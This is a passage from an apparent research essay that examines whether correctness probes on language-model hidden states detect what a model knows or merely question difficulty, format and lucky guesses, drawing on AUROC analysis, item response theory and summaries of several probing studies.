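Both s and g include grading mistakes. A right answer marked wrong because of its unexpected format adds to s, and a wrong answer accepted because it contains the word "Sweden" adds to g.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive the same formula for the more general problem of learning to predict true labels when the training labels are sometimes flipped. For a probe, the true label is whether the model knows the answer, and the training label is whether it answered correctly. The label is flipped when the model knows the answer but slips, or doesn't know it but guesses right.

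### Luck that a probe cannot predict

Suppose that s and g are the same for every hidden state. For any two states h₁ and h₂,

P(correct | h₁) − P(correct | h₂) = (1 − s − g)(k(h₁) − k(h₂))

If the model is right more often when it knows than when it guesses (1 − s > g), the first factor is positive, so the ideal probe ranks answers exactly as k(h) does. With s = 0.05 and g = 0.25, its output runs from 0.25 when the model is certainly guessing to 0.95 when it certainly knows. An output of 0.25 would be a bad estimate of the chance that the model knows, but AUROC depends only on the ranking.

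This result can still hold even if some guesses are more likely to succeed than others. If the reason for this difference is not reflected in the hidden state, the probe cannot use it, and g(h) stays constant because it is an average over all guesses with that hidden state.

Lucky guesses lower the AUROC, so even a perfect detector of knowledge can look mediocre. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 two-option questions. It knows 400 of the answers and gets them all right, and it guesses the other 600 and gets 300 right. A perfect detector scores every known answer 1 and every guess 0. Of the 700 correct answers, 400 are known, so a random correct answer has a 4/7 chance of outscoring every incorrect one. Otherwise it is a lucky guess and ties with the incorrect answers, and AUROC counts a tie as half a win. The AUROC is therefore 4/7 + ½ × 3/7, or 0.786. No probe could do better,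 because nothing distinguishes the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones.

More generally, let A be a detector's AUROC against knowledge itself, α the share of correct answers that are lucky, and β the share of incorrect answers that are slips. If luck and slips are pure chance, the AUROC against correctness is

0.5 + (1 − α − β)(A − 0.5)

In the example, α is 3/7 and β is 0, so a detector with A = 0.9 would score 0.729. The better of two detectors still scores higher. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) shows that training to maximize AUROC on labels with constant error rates also leads towards the right ranking, even when the rates are unknown. The errors can still hurt learning when data are limited.

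### Luck that a probe can predict

The ranking can fail when g varies with something the probe can detect. The simplest example is question format. A blind guess is right half the time when there are two options, but almost never on an open question.

Answers can also differ in how often they are right. Saynova and colleagues describe models that complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "was born in" and "London" often occur together in training text, whoever the subject is. On a benchmark with many people born in London, that answer would often be right, and a probe that reads the state after the answer could learn to favor "London". Guessing a country from a person's name is a third case, because the name is in the question and some names are much better clues than others.

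Such luck is systematic, but that has no bearing on whether the answer counts as knowledge, since a guess from a name can be insensitive to the facts and still succeed predictably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is 0.05 and that guesses succeed 90% of the time for people with telling names and 5% of the time for others. The ideal probe gives a pure guess about someone with a telling name a score of 0.90. If the name is no help but the model has an 80% chance of knowing the answer, the score is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.90, or 0.77. The probe therefore ranks an answer that is certainly a guess above one the model probably knows, and more training data would make it do so more consistently. If guesses from telling names succeeded 95% of the time, 1 − s − g(h) would be zero, and the labels for those questions would contain no information about whether the model knew.

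In an extreme case, a very small model studied by Villuri and colleagues answered yes to every logic question. It was right exactly when the conclusion was valid, so their probe for validity, which used the model's hidden state and had an AUROC of 0.96, would have predicted the model's correctness equally well. The model may have had latent knowledge of which conclusions were valid, but its answers did not depend on that knowledge, so every right answer was lucky.

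Even when luck varies, a higher k(h) still means a higher score if guesses succeed more often, and slips are no more common, where the model is more likely to know the answer. Menon and colleagues give an example in which this ranking fails because guesses succeed only where knowledge is unlikely. If there are no slips, and guesses succeed half the time when k(h) is at most 0.5 and never when it is higher, an answer with k(h) = 0.4 scores 0.7 and an answer with k(h) = 0.6 scores 0.6. This could happen on a benchmark with two-option questions about obscure facts and open-ended questions about familiar ones.

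### One AUROC, two detectors

In another invented example, a model knows none of the answers. It guesses on 500 two-option questions and gets 250 right, and it gets all 500 open questions wrong. A detector scores every two-option question 1 and every open question 0. The 250 correct answers, all to two-option questions, outscore the 500 incorrect answers to open questions and tie with the 250 incorrect answers to two-option questions, so the AUROC is 2/3 + ½ × 1/3, or 0.833. This detector uses only the format of the question, but its AUROC is higher than that of the perfect detector of knowledge in the earlier example.

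The comparison may seem unfair because the two detectors faced different questions. But the format detector also wins if we pool the examples into one benchmark of 2,000 questions:

| AUROC against correctness | 400 known, 600 guessed, all two-option | Nothing known, half two-option and half open | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector of knowledge | 0.786 | 0.5 | 0.711 |
| Detector of question format | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.738 |
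| Ideal correctness probe | 0.786 | 0.833 | 0.848 |

On the pooled benchmark, the ideal probe uses both what the model knows and the question format. It ranks known answers first, then guesses on two-option questions, then other answers to open questions. A researcher who saw only the AUROC of 0.848 could not tell how much of it came from knowledge. Researchers often choose the layer with the highest AUROC, which could favor format over knowledge, because a layer that encoded only the format would score higher than one that encoded only what the model knew.

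One remedy is to compare only questions that share a feature, such as format. Among the two-option questions alone, the format detector falls to 0.5 and the knowledge detector stays at 0.711. But this works only for features that researchers think to hold fixed, and a hidden state can encode many others. Experiments have measured how well question-side information as a whole predicts correctness.

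*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* uses a stricter version that compares a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, so the probe cannot succeed by recognizing hard questions. This also removes the effect of format, but not the effect of popular answers, because "London" can be a better guess than "Hull" for the same person.

### The guessing parameter in human testing

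People who design exams have long had to deal with lucky answers. In item response theory, a statistical theory of tests, the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability, θ, and on a few properties of the question. The three-parameter model is

P(correct | θ) = c + (1 − c) F(θ), where F(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply success rises with ability, and c, the guessing parameter, is the success rate that remains when ability is very low. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe a common interpretation in which the person knows the answer with probability F(θ) and otherwise guesses with success rate c. This is the probe's formula without slips, with F in place of k and c in place of g. Noventa, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter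 Item Response Theory Models*, write the version with a slip rate d as c + (1 − d − c)F(θ), which matches the probe's formula term for term.

Guessing makes a question less informative about the person answering it. Peh and colleagues show that it multiplies the information by 1 − c/P, where c is the chance that a guess is right and P is the person's overall chance of answering correctly. On a two-option question with c = 0.5, someone with an even chance of knowing the answer has P = 0.75, so the question gives a third of the information it would give if guesses never succeeded.

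For human tests, the question format is a rough guide to the guessing parameter c. *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix* (2010) suggests setting it to zero for open problems such as (3 + 2) × 2 and to 1/n for questions with n options. When *Extending Item Response Theory to Online Homework* (2014) fitted the parameter to students' free-response answers, it averaged only 0.031 on first attempts and hardly improved the fit. Guessing rates on multiple-choice questions can differ from 1/n. In *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010), a study of a physics test, one question had a guessing parameter of 0, possibly because a tempting wrong option attracted the weaker students. *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding* notes that able people may guess better than chance. Language models depart further from the rule, because a name that hints at the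 answer can give even an open question a very high guessing rate.

The three-parameter model treats c as a property of the question, the same for every test-taker. This is disputed even for people, and *Modeling person guessing as a random effect* argues that guessing is a trait of the person. But the assumption lets testers estimate c from how people of low ability do on the question. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) shows that this is hard. In a closely related model, the data constrain a question's guessing rate only through low scorers who get it wrong, so adding test-takers helps but adding questions does not. The paper finds the standard parameter at least as hard to estimate. Noventa and colleagues report that, if each person's ability is a separate unknown, the data can determine the three-parameter model's parameters only if they include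 at least four people of different abilities.

A correctness probe's labels all come from one model, however many questions it answers, and they only provide information about P(correct | h). Suppose that probability is 0.6 and the model never gets a question wrong when it knows the answer. The model might know the answer 60% of the time and never guess right, or know it 20% of the time and guess right in half of the remaining cases. More labels from the same model can't show which is true.

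Testing many models helps only partly. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted the three-parameter model to the answers of more than 3,000 language models. They warn that c may reflect memorized answers, learned heuristics or a preference for certain answers rather than random guessing. Dropping c made their ability estimates worse on one benchmark and had mixed effects on four others. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 models and found that c improved the fit on only one of eight benchmarks by one criterion and on none by a stricter one. But most of those benchmarks score whether a model refuses a request, so there is little to guess. Even a good estimate of c would describe how often weak models answer a question correctly, and the model under study may use a shortcut that they lack.

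Item response theory also assumes that, among people of the same ability, success on one question is independent of success on another. *Learning meets Assessment* (Deonovic, Yudelson and colleagues, 2018) lists this among the theory's three basic assumptions. The assumption holds for a student who picks options at random, but not for a model that guesses people's countries from their names, because its guesses about people with Swedish names tend to be right together. A probe can learn this pattern. Test designers who know that several questions share a text can treat them as one unit, but nobody has a complete list of the habits that link a language model's answers.

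Testers sometimes assign different guessing rates to different kinds of question. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) tries this for a vocabulary test in which people say whether a string of letters is a real word. Someone who always says yes, like the small model that answered yes to every logic question, gets every real word right and every invented one wrong. The testers can use separate rates because they know which words they invented.

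A researcher likewise needs evidence beyond the correctness labels to separate k from g for a language model. Peh and colleagues face a similar problem with exams that allow an AI assistant, since candidates can submit the assistant's answer as their own. They recommend directly measuring how often such shortcuts succeed on each question, using the most effective low-effort strategy instead of the most obvious one, and measuring again whenever the model or the wording changes.

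## The view that correctness probes read what a model knows

Many researchers think a correctness probe detects knowledge, despite the lucky answers in its training data. On this view, a model's hidden state depends on whether the model has retrieved the fact a question asks for, and the probe detects this difference, while lucky answers only make the labels noisier. *LUMOS* (2026) relies on this view. It trains a probe on one right and one wrong answer to each question, then uses the probe's average score for right answers to measure how much knowledge a model has retained, regardless of what the model outputs.

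If correctness probes read what a model knows, a probe trained on one subject should also work on others, because the model should retrieve facts about cities and painters in much the same way. The probe should also sometimes favor the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Researchers have found evidence of both.

### Transfer from trivia to other subjects

A probe could do well on new trivia questions just by learning which topics a model is good at. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore trained probes on trivia and tested them, unchanged, on other kinds of question. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and read the hidden state at the end of the question. As a baseline, they trained classifiers on the same trivia labels using only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among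 the six models.

| Test questions | Probe on hidden states | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Simple arithmetic, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
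| School mathematics in words (GSM8K) | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

On new trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. The probe did better for every model on birth years, cities and simple arithmetic, and for five of the six on Olympic events. Much of what the text classifier had learned about trivia apparently did not help on other subjects, while the probe had learned something that also predicts success on cities and birth years. Probes trained on as few as 160 trivia questions gave robust results, and 2,560 questions were enough to match a probe trained on more than 48,000.

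This is good evidence that the probe uses more than the topic of the question. It is weaker evidence that the probe detects knowledge, because one text model's summary of a question doesn't capture all the information in it. A language model's hidden states may simply be a better guide to how obscure a city or a person is. Ashuach and colleagues used a stricter baseline, the hidden states of other language models. They found that a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where models disagree, and no advantage in mathematics.

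Transfer also depended on the training data. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on the smaller datasets instead of trivia, most of the probes' directions in the space of hidden states were nearly perpendicular, so they had little in common. They concluded that some of these probes had learned cues specific to one dataset. The trivia probes probably transferred best because trivia questions cover so many topics that such cues are less useful.

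All the probes failed on school mathematics problems. A defender of the view can point out that a model that has just read a word problem has not yet worked through it, so its hidden state may not determine whether it will answer correctly. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) examines this possibility by probing hidden states while the model writes out its reasoning. The failure is harder to reconcile with the idea that one direction in the hidden states represents "I know this" for every kind of question.

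Orgad and colleagues had already found reasons to doubt that idea. They trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others, and at first the probes seemed to transfer fairly well. But the probabilities the model assigned to its own output predicted errors about as well. After the researchers subtracted the performance achievable with those probabilities, the probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as answering trivia questions and recalling who played a role in a film. If probes detect knowledge, they seem to detect a different kind for each skill.

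### Scores for "I don't know"

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt pressed them for an answer. These questions had lower probe scores than the questions that the models tried to answer and got wrong. Both responses were labeled incorrect in the training data, so the probe was not trained to score one below the other. The researchers suggest that the probe's direction also measures confidence, and that a model says "I don't know" only when its confidence is very low.

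Part of this result could arise because the probe detects the model's decision to write "I don't know" rather than the ignorance behind it. The probe reads the hidden states at the end of the question, which the model also uses to choose the first word of its answer, so those states may already represent the decision. Still, the model presumably bases the decision on something, plausibly on whether it has retrieved an answer.

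The most extreme scores for one model also fit this view. Among the birth years the model got right, the probe gave its highest scores to those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and its lowest to those of the actor Jim Carter and the filmmaker David Keith. If the probe detects knowledge, some of the low-scoring correct answers should be lucky guesses. The dataset should contain a few, since it has about 16,000 people and guessing at random from a plausible range of 50 years would succeed 2% of the time. But Darwin and Einstein are also the people whose birth years any model would be most likely to get right, so these examples fit equally well with the view that the probe detects easy questions.

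### Predicting whether code will work

Code offers a cleaner test because researchers can check whether it works by running it. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model 444 programming tasks and labeled each first attempt by whether it passed the task's tests. About 40% passed. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.881.

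Prompt length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.657, so the probe might have been using it. To check, Di Cicco used linear regression to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, and subtracted the predictions. A probe trained on what was left still reached 0.842. This shows that the probe does not depend on length in any simple way. But length is a crude measure of difficulty. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and a probe that could detect the hard ones would have done well without any information specific to this model.

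Luck is less of a problem here than with trivia, because a program written by blind guessing will rarely pass its tests. Few of the failures seem to have been slips, because when Di Cicco showed the model the error and let it try again up to four times, it recovered on only 20 of the 266 failed tasks. The labels therefore nearly separate the tasks the model could do from those it could not. However, knowing how to do something is different from knowing a fact, and the result cannot show how a probe treats a true answer the model guessed.

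### How researchers came to look for hidden knowledge

The probes discussed so far predict whether the model will be right. A stronger claim is that hidden states contain the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues argued for this in 2024, citing their probe's success in choosing among 30 answers to the same question.

Their other results support this view less clearly. They sorted questions by how the model's 30 answers varied, and trained further probes to recognize each type. These probes recognized questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but managed only 0.59 to 0.67 on questions to which it repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. The hidden states apparently indicate confusion more clearly than confident error. Yet a model that repeats a false answer does not know the true one, so a detector of knowledge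 should identify these cases too.

The 2024 study also did not define what it means for a model to know something it does not say. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides a definition and reports the most careful experiment in support of the view.

### Knowledge as ranking answers

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by how well one can use a model to rank possible answers. Take a question q, a set of correct answers, such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and a set of plausible incorrect ones, such as "London". A scoring method S uses the model to give each answer a number. The degree of knowledge for the question is then

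K = (number of pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (number of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording to save computation. The model counts as knowing the fact perfectly if K is 1, which means that every correct answer outranks every plausible incorrect one.

K is like an AUROC calculated for one question at a time, so a scoring method cannot raise it by recognizing easy questions.

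Knowledge in this sense is relative to the scoring method. An external method uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output. The researchers tried three:

- the probability of the whole answer;
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length;
- the probability that the model says an answer is correct when asked to check it.

They say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method, which can use the model's hidden states, gives a clearly higher average K than every external method. Their internal method was a linear probe.

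The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess. Someone's spouse could be any of billions of people, for example, while there are only about 200 capital cities. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added its most likely answer, and used another language model to judge which were correct. If the model had not produced the correct answer, they added it from their database.

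### Training on questions the model can answer

Gekhman and colleagues also changed how the probe is trained. If researchers simply label a model's own answers, most of the right ones are to questions the model knows the answer to, and most of the wrong ones are to questions it doesn't. A probe can then separate right answers from wrong ones by detecting whether the model knows the answer to the question, even if it can't identify which of two answers is correct.

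Their solution, knowledge-aware probing, trains only on questions to which the model probably knows the answer:

1. Ask the model a question and take its most likely answer.
2. Keep the question only if that answer exactly matches the database. The answer becomes a positive example.
3. Sample 200 more answers with the randomness turned up, and pick an incorrect one at random as the negative example.
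4. Collect 500 such questions on each of the four subjects, and train the probe on the hidden states that follow each question and answer.

The probe therefore has to separate a right from a wrong answer to the same question, on questions where the model presumably has the information to do so. The researchers did not test whether ordinary training would have worked less well, because one successful probe was enough to show that hidden knowledge exists.

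At the second step, lucky guesses can again count as knowledge. The researchers assume that a model likely knows an answer if it gives that answer the highest probability, but a confident guess based on a name would pass the same test. Choosing subjects with many possible answers reduces the problem. For example, a Swedish-sounding name would seldom be enough to identify a novelist's spouse.

### Answers the model never gave

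The probe ranked answers better than every external method for all three models and all four subjects. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method. This difference is relative, so if the external method ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a 40% improvement would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

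For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. But for 9% of all questions, the probe scored the database's correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had never produced it. Ranking answers by the probability the model gave them could not have put the correct one first, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples must have a very low probability. The probe had evidently learned more than how likely the model was to give each answer.

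The paper's example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Gemma never produced the database's answer, "Volvo Buses", although it occasionally produced "Volvo". The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465, "Volvo" 0.080 and every wrong answer 0.065 or less. It therefore ranked all eight pairs correctly, while the model's probabilities ranked only three correctly.

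This example shows the problem with lucky answers. Anyone could guess that Volvo makes the Volvo B58 without having heard of the bus, because the name contains most of the answer. The probe may have favored "Volvo Buses" because Gemma had stored the fact, or because the answer resembles the question. K is 1 in both cases, because the definition measures whether something in the model separates true answers from false ones, and a good cue can do that as well as a stored fact can.

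The way the researchers collected answers could also have helped the probe. They copied the correct answers they added from the database, while the incorrect ones came from the model. The positive training examples also matched the database's wording exactly. A probe could therefore have learned to favor the database's style of naming, in which "Volvo Buses" is more natural than "Volvo". Adding incorrect names from the same database to each list of candidates would test this. I don't expect style to explain the whole effect, because many of the sampled wrong answers, such as people's names, must have had the same style as the right ones.

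Hidden knowledge was also hard to use. When Gekhman and colleagues had the probe choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the database's answer to the candidates. A perfect chooser would have reached 44.3% from the samples alone. The researchers suggest that the right answers the probe passed over may have been guesses. If the view is correct, the probe should pass over such guesses, but they had no independent evidence of which answers were guesses, and using a low score as a sign of guessing assumes that the probe detects knowledge.

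### Answers that researchers can decode

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied the same gap in a single token. When a model failed to choose the first token of the right answer, they tested whether that token could still be read from the model's middle layers. They counted it as readable if it scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question.

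They read the hidden states in three ways, because each might give a different result. The first method applies the model's own final step, which turns hidden states into token scores, to earlier layers. The second does the same after correcting for differences between layers, and the third is a trained probe. Across eight models, the probe identified the right token in 27% to 31% of failures. An identical probe trained with randomly chosen "right" answers did so in only 10% to 15%, close to the one in nine expected by chance with eight alternatives. The other two methods identified the right token in 23% to 43% of failures.

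In a substantial minority of errors, the hidden states therefore contain some information about the right answer. But the three methods often disagreed about which errors, and all three found the answer in only 10% to 16% of failures. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating a readable answer as a belief, because whether a model "knows" a fact would then depend on the researcher's choice of method.

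They also tried to make the models give the right answer by raising the support for its first token in the final hidden state to the level typical of each model's successes. The models then chose that token in 83% to 92% of failures, but the complete answer was right in only 30% to 38%. Failures with a readable answer were no easier to repair than the rest, although they would be expected to be easier if readable answers were facts that the model knew and had nearly produced.

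Their best evidence that models know things they fail to express came from changing the prompt's format. For 18 to 45 questions per model, the model answered correctly under one format and wrongly under another. Copying the hidden state from the successful prompt into a late layer of the failing one restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying it from a successful prompt about a different fact did so in at most 12%. The model could evidently produce these answers, and a small change in format stopped it. But an answer that depends on the prompt's format may not be safe, even when it is right.

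Another paper with the same main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), tests for unexpressed answers without looking inside the model. It supplies the first token of the correct answer and lets the model produce the rest, then compares this with supplying the first token of a similar wrong answer. The comparison is necessary because a first token is a strong hint. A model asked which English novelist wrote a book could complete "Jane" with "Austen" without knowing who wrote it.

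### Does the probe work out the answer itself?

A probe is a trained classifier, so it might compute the right answer from information in the hidden state that the model never combined. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested this possibility with three-digit sums such as 327 + 471. They read the hidden state of a 2-billion-parameter model at the equals sign, and trained one set of probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict the first digit of the true sum. In the last layers, both sets reached over 90% accuracy on data in which the model was wrong about half the time. Comparing the two predictions detected the model's errors, also with over 90% accuracy.

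However, the hidden state also contains the question, so a probe could find the true sum by reading 327 and 471 and adding them itself. Sun and colleagues addressed this objection by testing an early layer, where probes could read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have predicted the sum accurately from that layer too, but they did so only from much later layers.

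The simplest successful probe projects the hidden state onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, as on a clock face. Such a probe has little capacity to add numbers, so the model must have done most of the calculation, though perhaps not all of it. The first digit of 327 + 471 is just 3 + 4 unless the other digits carry a one, so a late layer may contain nearly all of the calculation, with the probe finishing it. Sun and colleagues similarly think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result, which the model itself may not fully use.

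Their error detectors were also about 85% accurate, without further training, on word problems in which the model wrote each step as an equation. When the researchers told the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and had it try again, it corrected at most 21 of the 178 errors the detector had caught. The model evidently could make only limited use of the information that made its errors detectable.

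The objection is much weaker for obscure facts. A question about someone's marriage does not imply the spouse's name, and a linear probe trained on other couples could not have learned it. If the probe ranks the right name first, the information almost certainly came from the model. The objection still applies to facts that follow a pattern. A probe can learn that Swedish-sounding names go with "Sweden", or that products with "Volvo" in their name are made by Volvo, and then find the answer by the same shortcut that produces lucky guesses.

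### Balancing the labels with "True" and "False"

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, try to design labels that remove shortcuts. They append the word "True" or "False" to an answer the model generated and train a probe to predict whether the word fits. "True" after a right answer and "False" after a wrong one count as agreement, and the other two combinations count as disagreement. All four combinations are equally common in the training data.

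Each answer can appear with either word, so features of the question or answer alone do not predict the label. Long answers may be wrong more often, for example, but they are as likely as short ones to be in the agreement class. The appended word alone does not predict the label either, so the researchers conclude that a probe can beat chance only by combining the word with the model's representation of whether the answer is correct.

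They trained a small non-linear probe on trivia for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, then tested it on two other datasets. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting false answers, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. The new probes beat ordinary correctness probes in five of the six comparisons, although the ordinary ones did better on trivia for two of the three models. Ordinary probes would be expected to show this pattern if they rely on cues specific to their training data. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the ordinary probes read the hidden state at the end of the answer, while the new ones read it at the added word.

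The balanced labels do not remove as much as they seem to, because a non-linear probe can combine the added word with any feature that predicts correctness. Suppose that a model answers 80 of 100 easy questions correctly and 20 of 100 hard ones, and that each answer appears once with each word:

| Question and added word | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, "True" | 80 | 20 |
| Easy, "False" | 20 | 80 |
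| Hard, "True" | 20 | 80 |
| Hard, "False" | 80 | 20 |

Difficulty alone doesn't predict the label, since easy questions have 100 cases of each label, and so do hard ones. But a probe that predicts agreement when an easy question is paired with "True" or a hard question with "False" is right 80% of the time. It reaches an AUROC of 0.8 without using the answer, the same as difficulty alone would achieve with ordinary labels. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may work this way, which would leave it open to the same shortcuts as before.

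A linear probe cannot combine the two features in this way by itself, because it can only add their contributions. The linear probes in the study scored lower on trivia, but the best of them still reached 0.61 to 0.71. The models must therefore have combined the added word with something before the probe read the hidden state. That something could have been the correctness of the answer or the familiarity of the question.

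If a probe can tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, the question's difficulty can't explain its success. Bhandari and colleagues test at most one right and one wrong answer per question, but a question may contribute only one answer, in which case difficulty can still help the probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* directly compares right and wrong answers to the same question. Early in a model's reasoning, hidden states separated these answers, even though they added little to a measure of difficulty for comparing answers to different questions. This supports the view that probes can detect something about the answer itself.

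Correct guesses still count as correct when labels are balanced or answers are paired. A correct "Sweden" followed by "True" counts as agreement whether the model recalled the fact or guessed it from a name. With paired answers, a probe can learn to prefer "Sweden" to "Norway" because "Sweden" suits the name.

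## The view that correctness probes read how hard the question is

Most language models can name the capital of France, but few can name the mayor of a small French town in 1911. Anyone can predict this without looking inside a model, because some questions are easy for nearly every model and others are hard. A correctness probe might also be estimating how hard the question is, using what the hidden state contains about it.

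The argument for this view is based on comparing the probe with a predictor that is given the question but has no access to the model answering it. If this predictor matches the probe's AUROC in predicting which of the model's answers are right, then that AUROC is no evidence that the probe detects what the model knows. The probe might still be detecting knowledge, since two predictors can reach the same score in different ways.

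A probe that detects only difficulty would still be useful. A question is usually easy because many texts state the answer, which also makes any given model likely to have stored it. The probe would fail when a model differs from the average, for example by having learned an obscure fact or getting a famous one wrong. It would also give high scores to questions that are merely easy to guess.

### Topic, format and faulty answer keys

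In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) distinguish question-side information, such as the topic, from model-side information, such as whether the model has stored the fact. They argue that a predictor shows self-awareness only if it uses model-side information, and they describe three ways to predict correctness without it.

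Some datasets have incomplete answer keys. In ParaRel, for example, the only accepted answer to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, but a model that answers "mathematics" is marked incorrect. If many questions about people's fields have this defect, a probe can learn to predict failure whenever it detects a question of that type.

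Topic is another shortcut for predicting correctness. Llama 3 8B got nearly all the questions right in some of ParaRel's topics and nearly all wrong in others, so the topic alone is often enough to predict the label. The question's format helps too. On Mintaka, a dataset of trivia questions, the model got 73% of yes-or-no questions right, but only 55% of those that ask for a person, place or other entity and 40% of those that ask for a number.

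Some tests of self-knowledge require no information about the model. Seo and colleagues cite SelfAware, a dataset that tests whether models recognize unanswerable questions, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The correct classification is the same for every model, whatever the model knows, so the test measures reading comprehension.

### Predicting success with a model that knows very little

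Researchers can remove a shortcut only if they notice it. Seo and colleagues therefore proposed a way to measure the effect of all question-side information together, which they call the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE:

1. Ask Llama 3 8B the questions and record which it gets right.
2. Give the same questions to sBERT, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers summarizing its meaning.
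3. Train a classifier on those numbers to predict whether Llama was right.
4. Test the classifier on new questions. Its score is the AQE.

sBERT has 22.7 million parameters, which is enough to detect a question's topic and format, but the researchers assume it stores too few facts for its own knowledge to matter. It also has no access to Llama's hidden states. Even so, the AQE ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 AUROC on six datasets.

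They then subtracted the AQE from the AUROC of a probe on Llama's hidden states and treated the difference as the contribution of model-side information. They repeated this on versions of four datasets with fewer shortcuts, made by leaving out certain formats, testing on topics absent from the training data, or both. The table's last column divides the difference by the gap between the AQE and a perfect score of 1.

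| Dataset | Probe | AQE | Difference | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 | 35% |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 | 30% |
| Mintaka | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.104 | 31% |
| Mintaka, fewer formats and new topics | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 | 29% |
| HotpotQA | 0.806 | 0.684 | 0.122 | 39% |
| HotpotQA, no two-choice questions | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 | 40% |
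| Explain (long answers) | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 | 50% |
| Explain, new topics | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 | 17% |

The probe's AUROC fell on every dataset when shortcuts were removed, so part of its original score came from them. Its lead over the outsider grew on the three datasets with short answers, and Seo and colleagues conclude that probes use more model-side information when shortcuts are scarce. The last column suggests that the lead grew simply because the outsider's score fell, which left more room above it. On the original ParaRel questions, the outsider's AUROC was already 0.826, so a probe could beat it by at most 0.174. As a share of the available room, the probe's lead hardly changed on these three datasets.

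The probe beat this outside model on every dataset, so the results do not support the extreme view that probes detect only shortcuts of this kind. But the difference between their scores may overstate or understate the model-side contribution. A small model such as sBERT is probably worse than Llama at estimating how obscure a composer is, so the difference includes some question-side information and may be too large. It may also be too small, because a famous fact is both easy in general and likely to be stored in Llama, and the subtraction attributes all of this overlap to the question.

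The researchers also predicted correctness from the probabilities of the model's most likely first words when they told it to answer in one word. This confidence score is a single number, while the probe reads a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Yet confidence predicted correctness better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.731 against 0.703 on new topics in ParaRel and 0.755 against 0.728 on the version of Mintaka with the fewest shortcuts. A single number can carry little information about the topic, so the probe had apparently learned associations with particular topics that didn't help on new ones.

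### Predictors that work for many models

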